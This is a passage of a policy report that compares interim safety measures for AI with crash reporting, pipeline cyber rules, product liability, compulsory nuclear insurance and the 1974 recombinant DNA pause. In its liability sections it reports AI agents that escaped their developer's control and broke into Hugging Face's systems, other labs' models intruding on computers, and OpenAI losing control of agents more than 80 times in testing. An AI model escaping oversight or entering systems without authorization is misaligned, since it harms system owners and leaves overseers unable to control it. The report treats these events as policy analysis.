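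Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer that can monitor its cars to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition and replied that the definition already covers information from any source. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because a manufacturer can still limit what it learns.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

The order had its hardest test in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

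According to the *Consent Order*, NHTSA's 2024 settlement with Cruise, the company gave the agency a video of the whole incident the next day. But Cruise omitted the dragging from the written report it filed later that day and from its ten-day update. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about it all along.

California acted first, on 24 October, when its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department accused the company of showing officials only the part of the video up to the first stop, and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. Lawyers hired by the company later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's employees had not pointed out the dragging.

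Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Fortune (2024) reported. Almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to report to the agency every 90 days on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety targets. It also reviewed its past reports and added missing details to four of them. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

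The order therefore had some force, but mainly as a way to punish Cruise afterwards. NHTSA had already learned about the dragging from the video, and the order did not take the cars off the road. California could do that within weeks because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate.

The small size of the fine was another weakness, and losing its permits cost Cruise far more. NHTSA can currently charge up to $27,874 a day for each violation. At that rate, 31 days for the first incomplete report and 23 days for the second would come to about $1.5 million, close to what Cruise paid. The match may be a coincidence, since the settlement also covered Cruise's earlier reports. Daily fines add up so slowly that a company would have to withhold a single report for more than 13 years to reach the order's maximum of $139 million.

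### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the reports, warns against using them to rank companies, for several reasons. Companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Some cars automatically alert their manufacturer to a crash, while other manufacturers may hear of one only if the owner complains. Two companies may report the same crash, and some have confused automated driving with driver assistance in their reports.

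Suppose two manufacturers sell cars with driver assistance.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 50 million | 10 million |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Share the manufacturer learns of | 90% | 25% |
| Reported crashes | 90 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Company A reports nine times as many crashes as Company B, although B's system crashes twice as often per mile. Dividing by mileage helps but still puts the two in the wrong order, because A knows much more about its cars than B does about its cars. A would even rank worse for installing equipment that detects crashes.

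Several groups asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it refused. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order serves as an early warning of defects, and that comparing companies would change its purpose and increase its cost. An investigator can decide whether to examine a particular crash without knowing the fleet's mileage. But after Cruise filed incomplete reports, NHTSA required it to report mileage by zip code, which suggests that mileage is useful for judging a whole company. Without it, the public cannot tell whether automated vehicles became safer or more dangerous while the temporary order was in force.

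The 2025 changes make trends harder to read as well. A fall in reports after June 2025 could simply mean that fewer crashes qualified.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of US pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines, although it had the power to issue binding rules. It also had few people to promote the guidelines. Congress's auditors found that in 2014 its pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee.

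On 7 May 2021, criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had asked Colonial to undergo a voluntary security review, but the company had put it off. Its chief executive told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had caused the delay.

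Colonial reported the attack to the FBI, which brought in CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's acting head told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency directly.

TSA issued an emergency directive on 27 May. Operators of the most important pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator reachable at any time, and compare their security with the voluntary guidelines within 30 days. TSA could act this fast because the law lets it skip public comment in an emergency. A directive lasts beyond 90 days only if a board of senior officials ratifies it.

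A second directive followed in July and required specific protections against attack. Operators complained that these requirements did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines, and a year later TSA rewrote the directive to set goals that each company could meet in its own way, under a plan that TSA approved. TSA had to change the reporting duty only slightly, extending the deadline from 12 hours to 24. An agency in a hurry can write a workable reporting duty more easily than a workable safety standard, because a reporting duty doesn't require the agency to know in advance which precautions are best.

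Reporting alone would not have stopped the Colonial attack, since the duty begins only once a company has found an incident, but it could have warned other operators sooner. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the directives made pipelines safer, because TSA treats the incident reports as sensitive security information and does not publish them, as NHTSA does with its own.

Both directives expire unless TSA renews them, which it has done repeatedly. TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, and in May 2025, four years after the attack, that rule was still unfinished.

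### The cyber reporting law still waiting for its rule

The Colonial attack also helped persuade Congress to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. The law covers pipelines, hospitals, banks, water systems and other essential services. Organizations will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

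The reporting duty is well designed on paper. CISA can demand information from an organization that fails to report, issue a subpoena if it refuses, and ask the Justice Department to take it to court. The law exempts reports from public-records requests, and regulators generally cannot punish a company based on its report alone.

But none of this binds anyone until CISA finishes a rule that defines who must report and what counts as substantial. The law gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to complete it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, which made the final version due in October 2025. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that the agency missed that deadline and then aimed for September 2026, and that a shutdown of its parent department caused some of the delay. CISA sent the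 rule to the White House for review on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). It was still under review on 10 November, more than four and a half years after the law passed.

The rule is difficult to write. CISA's proposal would have covered more than 316,000 organizations, many of which already report to someone else. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) points out that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

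Meanwhile, CISA still relies on voluntary reports. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency has added questions about attackers' methods to its voluntary form. Better questions make each report more useful, but a company that wants to keep an attack quiet can still decline to file one, unless another rule requires it to. Pipeline operators had a binding duty within three weeks of the Colonial attack because TSA could use a power it already had. Congress gave CISA a new power that depended on a rule, and imposed no temporary duty in the meantime. An AI reporting bill that left its main definitions to a later rule would risk the same delay.

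### Do temporary duties replace permanent rules?

Reporting preserved the information function, but the other three depended on powers the regulator had from elsewhere.

| Function | Vehicle order | Pipeline directives | CIRCIA before its final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Mandatory crash reports, mostly public | Mandatory incident reports, not public | Voluntary reports |
| Standard | None for how well an automated system must drive | Security goals, from the second directive | None |
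| Independent check | NHTSA can investigate a crash | TSA can inspect | None |
| Consequences | Fines and recalls | Fines | None |

NHTSA could use the reports to secure recalls because it already had authority over defective vehicles. An agency without that authority could have done little more than publish them.

NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026, nearly five years after the reporting order. It is still drafting a rule to make the order permanent, which was already on its agenda in spring 2025, according to the law firm Sidley. NHTSA has also withdrawn a proposed program for evaluating automated vehicles.

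A temporary duty could cause delays like these by making the permanent rule seem less urgent. A temporary duty can also become hard to improve. When NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to keep collecting crash reports for another three years, it rejected most suggested changes because they would alter the nature of the order. It noted that the public might be able to raise them again if the agency proposed a permanent rule.

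The temporary duties probably did not cause all of the delay in permanent rules. CIRCIA's rule is more than a year late, even though most of the organizations it will cover had no temporary version of its duty. Permanent rules are slow to write, and regulators would have known much less in the meantime without the vehicle order and the pipeline directives.

The greater danger may be that a temporary duty is easy to weaken or lose. NHTSA announced the 2025 changes to its order in April, and they took effect less than eight weeks later. The order expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. NHTSA also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, because a company does not have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The office last granted a three-year approval in March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA was asking the office to reinstate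 it. Companies were still reporting that month, but a company that wanted to stop might have had an argument for doing so.

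## Can liability hold firms to account before rules apply?

Lawsuits can hold a firm to account before any safety rule applies to it, because the general law on carelessness, defective products, hacking and deception already covers companies. They work best when victims can trace the harm to a firm that can afford to pay compensation. They protect poorly against catastrophes, and compensation often arrives years after the harm.

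### Legal routes without a safety statute

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that a firm owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused them a loss. Suppose a model belonging to Northmoor, the invented developer, deletes another company's files before parliament has passed any AI law. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have tested the model first. The company that owned the files could probably claim, but customers who lost only income while its service was down might not be able to, because courts often reject claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost trade when a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove residents from the area.

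Under product liability, a victim may not have to prove carelessness if the product was unreasonably dangerous. Courts first have to decide whether software counts as a product or a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. Product liability is unlikely to cover a model that a developer uses only in-house, since nobody has bought it.

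Hacking laws let the owner of a computer sue an intruder, but usually only if the intruder acted knowingly or intentionally. That requirement fits a human intruder better than a developer whose agents did something it had not planned. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But plaintiffs suing under hacking laws still have to prove what the company knew.

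Deception claims depend on what a firm has said about itself. US regulators built much of their early oversight of online privacy on such claims. No general federal law required a website to have a privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that broke its own. Facebook agreed to settle one such case in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

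### How a pledge helps a lawsuit, and what withdrawing it does

A written pledge can be evidence of what proper care requires. If Northmoor promised that an outside laboratory would test every model, a victim could use the promise to show that Northmoor knew about the danger and thought the test was practical. Similar pledges from its competitors would suggest that testing was normal in the industry.

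US courts generally treat this kind of evidence as relevant but not decisive, since a firm may promise more than reasonable care requires and a whole industry may do too little. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time.

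If Northmoor openly withdraws its pledge, customers who sign up afterwards may be unable to claim that it deceived them. A victim suing for negligence can still cite the old pledge and ask why Northmoor stopped doing something it once considered necessary. Northmoor may have a good answer, for instance that the laboratory's tests did not predict real accidents.

A company can't always escape an old promise by rewriting it. In 2004 the FTC acted against the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then changed its policy and rented out details it had collected under the old one. AI safety promises offer less of this protection, because the people whose computers a model attacks may never have dealt with its developer.

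Precise promises are the easiest to enforce. Florida alleges that OpenAI devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety after promising 20%, according to Tokenfeed, a small news site. A court could test that allegation against OpenAI's records, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had taken safety "seriously". Deception law therefore gives firms the same reason as SB 53 to promise less.

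### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should rely on lawsuits and when it should set rules in advance. Lawsuits have the advantage if firms know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm can choose its own precautions. Lawsuits can also be cheaper to administer, since courts act only after something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage if a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or if its victims might never successfully sue.

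A firm worth $10 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm creates an expected harm of 1% × $100 billion, or $1 billion. Because the firm can lose no more than it has, its own expected loss is 1% × $10 billion, or $100 million, which is a tenth of the expected harm.

A safeguard that removed this risk for $300 million would leave society $700 million better off. But the firm would spend $300 million to save $100 million, so its shareholders would be better off accepting the risk. The firm's incentive to adopt the safeguard is even weaker if victims cannot always prove their case and have to wait for their money.

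| What the calculation includes | Expected cost to the firm | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment for all harm | $1 billion | 100% |
| The firm can pay only $10 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| Victims win only half the time | $50 million | 5% |
| Payment comes ten years later, discounted at 7% a year | About $25 million | About 2.5% |

The legal test also affects how much a firm has reason to spend on safeguards. Suppose the best safeguard available only halves the risk. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes would cut its expected cost from $100 million to $50 million by adopting it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that adopted it might owe nothing, because it had taken reasonable care. It would then have reason to spend up to $100 million on the safeguard, rather than $50 million, but that is still far less than the $500 million in expected harm that the safeguard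 prevents.

The largest frontier developers, each worth far more than $10 billion, could easily pay for the damage at Hugging Face, and probably for the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. They could not pay for a pandemic that began with a model's advice. Liability can fail even for small harms, because a company will not sue over an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and two of the victims of Anthropic's models hadn't noticed theirs.

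Shavell recommended using liability and regulation together, since neither alone gives firms the right incentive. Rules can require a minimum of care even from a firm that could never pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to take more care when they know of a danger the regulator has missed.

### The e-cigarette settlements came after the peak

Juul's e-cigarettes spread among US teenagers while federal review was on hold, and the company eventually faced thousands of lawsuits. In May 2019, North Carolina became the first state to sue, accusing Juul of marketing to minors and misleading the public about nicotine.

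| Date | Who settled with Juul | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | North Carolina | $40 million |
| September 2022 | 33 states and Puerto Rico | $438.5 million |
| December 2022 | About 10,000 plaintiffs, including families and school districts | Undisclosed, reportedly $1.7 billion |
| April 2023 | Six states and Washington, D.C. | $462 million |
| April 2023 | Minnesota, jointly with Juul's investor Altria | $60.5 million |

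The settlements cost Juul money and also restricted its conduct. The 2022 agreement with the states barred it from showing anyone under 35 in its marketing, using cartoons or paying influencers. Through its lawsuit, North Carolina also obtained internal documents that the company had not volunteered, and these later became public.

The settlements came late. Teenage vaping peaked in 2019, two years before the first one in the table and about four years before the last. Juul had already pulled most flavors and suspended its US advertising by the end of 2019, under pressure from regulators, the public and the lawsuits. By 2022 more teenage vapers were using Puff Bar, a disposable brand, than Juul. The threat of liability may have encouraged Juul's earlier changes, but the settlements mostly bound the company to conduct it had already adopted.

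The health groups' lawsuit against the Food and Drug Administration produced a new deadline for the whole industry in 16 months, while North Carolina took 25 months to settle with one company. A court can order a regulator to apply an existing law without having to work out who was hurt, by whom and how badly.

Juul also shows that a firm can lose its ability to pay before its liabilities come due. Altria, the maker of Marlboro, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul in December 2018. By mid-2022 it valued the stake at $450 million, implying that all of Juul was worth about $1.3 billion. The settlements in the table add up to roughly twice that. Juul raised money from investors and spread many of the payments over several years. An AI developer's high valuation likewise doesn't guarantee that it could compensate victims after a disaster, since the disaster might destroy that valuation.

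### The Price-Anderson Act and compulsory insurance

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, a single accident could cost more than a company could pay. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them.

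The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed that year, required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act limited total liability to the sum of the two. This made $560 million available to victims, only 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case.

The arrangement was supposed to last ten years, by which time insurers would have enough experience to offer more. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024, when it extended the arrangement to the end of 2065. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a pool. If damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance, every operator has to contribute. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and the pool brings the total to about $16 billion.

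The act has compensated victims reasonably well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers quickly began paying evacuees' living costs. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. But no US accident has led to claims close to the cap. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone for the Fukushima accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, nearly $70 billion at the time.

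Its effect on safety is harder to judge. Compulsory insurance gives operators a stronger financial reason to run their reactors safely if premiums reflect their safety records, and the pool gives them a reason to worry about one another's reactors. The liability cap weakens these incentives by removing the firms' responsibility for the worst outcomes. Federal regulators licensed and inspected reactors throughout, so the record cannot show whether insurance would have kept them safe without inspection.

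A similar scheme for AI would need willing insurers. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The lawsuits against AI developers

By mid-November 2026, two states and several advocacy groups had sued over the dangers of frontier AI. None of the cases had reached a final judgment by early December.

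| Date | Plaintiff | Defendants | Main claims | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deception, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | Damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | OpenAI | Unlawful access to computers | An injunction and legal fees |
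| 12 November | Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Unfair competition | An injunction |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Public nuisance, misleading statements | An injunction, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |

LASST, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly broke into Hugging Face's systems and took or used data from them. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST can point to an OpenAI team that had seen agents reach the internet in May, but that does not show that OpenAI knew they would enter Hugging Face's systems.

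LASST also has to show that it was itself injured, although nobody hacked it. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST relies on the "dozens of hours" its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the incident. That argument might succeed, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an association could sue after diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatened its members' interests. If LASST wins, the main order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering computers without authorization, through its agents or otherwise. OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it did so again, but it could choose its own safeguards.

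Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the company's chief executive instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million. LASST's founder said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Firms that do business with one another may have good reason to stay out of court, so even a clear victim may not sue.

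California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September as part of an investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state then sued. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then failed to follow its own policies. It also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

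The state sued under general nuisance and unfair competition laws over an incident that its own officials had found too small to report under SB 53. Liability can therefore apply to incidents that fall outside a rule's scope. The lawsuit came within about four months of the attack, much faster than with Juul, though a judgment could take years.

According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI objects that California is singling it out over a problem that every major lab faces. Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins support the claim that other labs share the problem. But a firm can be liable for a failing that its whole industry shares, as the tugboat owners learned.

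The size of any penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each time someone received a misleading statement, the total could be very large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

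California and OpenAI are already in dispute over evidence. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can compel OpenAI to produce more, but until then the state has to build much of its case from what the company has chosen to reveal.

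Florida sued OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Its ten counts include product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation over OpenAI's safety claims, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. If a judge granted the injunction, Florida would gain a form of independent checking that its legislature has not enacted. The judge would also have to decide, before a trial and without a technical agency, which guardrails were good enough.

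### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful result. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it that October.

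A broader reform, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so safety regulation can make lawsuits easier to win.

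The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, or the loss of personal data files. It also does not cover a prototype that a company never puts on the market or into service. In such cases, victims in Europe must still rely on each country's ordinary law of negligence.

### The case against broad liability

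Developers keep only part of the value that a useful model creates, so making them pay for every harm could discourage products that do more good than damage. For example, by the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had helped drive most US manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation program and protecting manufacturers from most lawsuits. Vaccine makers were still supervised after this change because vaccines already needed federal approval, but US frontier AI developers need no such approval.

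Courts may also reach inconsistent results. Florida and California both rely on public nuisance, an old and flexible doctrine that judges interpret differently from state to state. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the trial court had extended nuisance law too far. A developer can't easily design safeguards around a standard that varies by state and becomes clear only after an accident. Broad liability could also push dangerous work into small companies with little to lose, which lawsuits deter least.

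For AI safety, the most serious objection to liability is that it could make developers less candid. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, and California quoted OpenAI's own count of its losses of control. Lawyers for other developers might now advise them to write less down and keep outside investigators away. Legislators could limit the use of incident reports in court, as Congress did for cyberattack reports under CIRCIA, while still letting victims sue over the incident itself. That protection would work best alongside a duty to report, because a company that expects a lawsuit may otherwise prefer to say nothing.

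## Can pauses, emergency rules and supervised industry bodies cover the interval?

Pauses, emergency rules and industry bodies can reduce danger before permanent rules arrive. They work best when someone can already withhold something firms need, such as a grant, permit or insurance. In 1974, genetic engineers postponed some experiments until safety rules existed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling, but a court blocked the order within a month. Nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it still operates.

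### The genetic engineers' halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew how likely such an infection was.

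In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment, in a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

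About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that a law professor warned them they could be sued over an accident. The lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to agree on something before outsiders wrote the rules for them. On the last morning they voted to resume most recombinant DNA work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

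The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment. The lowest level required little more than wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Scientists were still to postpone the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly infectious germs.

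NIH's advisory committee immediately adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The permanent guidelines came 16 months later, on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules and bound NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors from that day, according to NIH (1976).

### Why the scientists waited

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists universally observed the 1974 halt. No one has documented a breach, but Berg was the halt's organizer, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. Fredrickson mentions a similar agreement from the same period, in which the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis shared hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions. A number of them did not keep it.

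The promise was easy to keep for several reasons. It covered only two kinds of experiment, so most laboratories had other work to do. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders knew one another. A scientist who secretly broke the halt would have gained little, because credit goes to whoever publishes first.

Most of these scientists also depended on public money. NIH had not yet made the halt a condition of its grants, but a researcher who ignored it would soon have to ask NIH for more funding. In France, the government's research agency imposed a similar halt when it reviewed grants that summer.

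The full halt also lasted only seven months, and everyone knew a meeting would reconsider it. The interim rules that followed were already under strain by the spring of 1976, when the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", according to Fredrickson in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, released the guidelines without waiting for an environmental review that took another 16 months.

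Commercial pressure was only beginning at the time of the halt. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the call for a halt, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. A halt that started a few years later would have had to restrain companies competing to sell insulin.

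### Whom the guidelines did not bind

At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the work they funded, but private companies remained free to ignore them. Most chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but neither house voted on any of them. Some states and cities passed their own rules.

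NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets that companies submitted for review, which was a practical problem for companies that wanted to cooperate. Fredrickson still listed this problem as unsolved more than two years after the guidelines took effect.

Even funded scientists sometimes broke the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified in their work on the insulin gene. The public learned of it months later from a report in the journal *Science*. NIH did take grant money away from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. The guidelines therefore carried consequences only for people who needed NIH's funds.

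The main drawback was delay. NIH had written no procedure for changing the guidelines, so they barely changed for two and a half years while evidence accumulated that they were too strict. Researchers had to do many harmless experiments in scarce high-security laboratories. The revised version, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and allowed for the guidelines' eventual end.

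*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports no documented harm to public health from the technology after 20 years and millions of experiments. The halt probably prevented few accidents, if any, because the danger was much smaller than the scientists who called for the halt had feared. They could not have known that in 1974. Delaying two kinds of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice for finding out how to proceed, but the much longer delay in relaxing the guidelines is harder to defend.

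### Deepwater Horizon and the rule that was still pending

Offshore oil companies had a voluntary safety standard long before the government required one. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US lobby group, published it in 1993. It described how to manage risk, for example by studying hazards, maintaining equipment and choosing competent contractors.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
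| May 2006 | The regulator announces that it may make safety management mandatory |
| 17 June 2009 | The regulator proposes a rule |
| 20 April 2010 | The Deepwater Horizon rig explodes |
| 28 May 2010 | The government suspends deepwater drilling for six months |
| 22 June 2010 | A judge blocks the suspension |
| 12 July 2010 | The government issues a new suspension |
| 12 October 2010 | The government lifts it |
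| 14 October 2010 | Emergency drilling rules take effect |
| 15 November 2010 | The safety management rule takes effect, with a year to comply |

The regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, had studied accident reports and traced most accidents to failures in one or more of four areas: hazard analysis, control of changes to plans and equipment, written operating procedures, and keeping equipment in working order. Its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2009) proposed making all four mandatory. BP objected to such detailed rules and told the regulator that voluntary programs had been very successful. In *Safety environmental management system requirements change*, the trade magazine E&P expected a final rule in June 2010.

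Two months before that date, oil and gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed. Workers had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, did not seal the well.

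The pending rule would have addressed some of this. BP had changed its plan for closing the well several times in the final days without a formal review of the risks, which control of changes is meant to prevent. The requirement to keep equipment in working order would have applied to the poorly maintained blowout preventer. But the rule set no technical standard for cement or for pressure tests. BP also had its own safety management system, and having one did not ensure that people followed it.

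The timing makes it even less likely that this one rule would have saved the rig. The final version gave companies a year to comply, so it would have had to be final by April 2009 to bind BP by April 2010. The regulator didn't propose it until two months after that date. The longer delay matters more, because the regulator had first raised the idea almost four years before the explosion. If it had finished the rule within two and a half years, BP would have had a legal duty to manage these risks by the time of the explosion, though an inspector would still have had to notice that BP was managing them badly.

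### The drilling moratorium in court

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling 38 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, stopping work on 33 rigs. The government had clear legal power to do this because it leases the seabed to oil companies and can order them to suspend work.

Companies that supply ships and services to the rigs sued over the suspension. Judge Martin Feldman ruled that it was probably arbitrary because the government had not shown that it had considered alternatives, according to the legal publisher ELR's summary, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Feldman asked whether one crash made every airplane dangerous in his ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). The Interior Department had also weakened its case with a report that wrongly implied that outside engineers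 had endorsed the suspension.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that Congress had explicitly wanted drilling suspended when necessary to protect the environment, and that the judge had ignored the emergency. The well was still leaking, and nobody yet knew why the blowout preventer had failed, which was a strong reason to pause similar drilling. But the government could have supported the pause with better evidence and written a narrower order.

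The ruling had little practical effect. An appeals court declined to restore the suspension partly because the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume, according to ELR. Companies had little reason to restart expensive work that a new order might soon stop. Four days after the appeals court's decision, Salazar issued a new order that covered rigs with particular kinds of equipment instead of every well below a certain depth.

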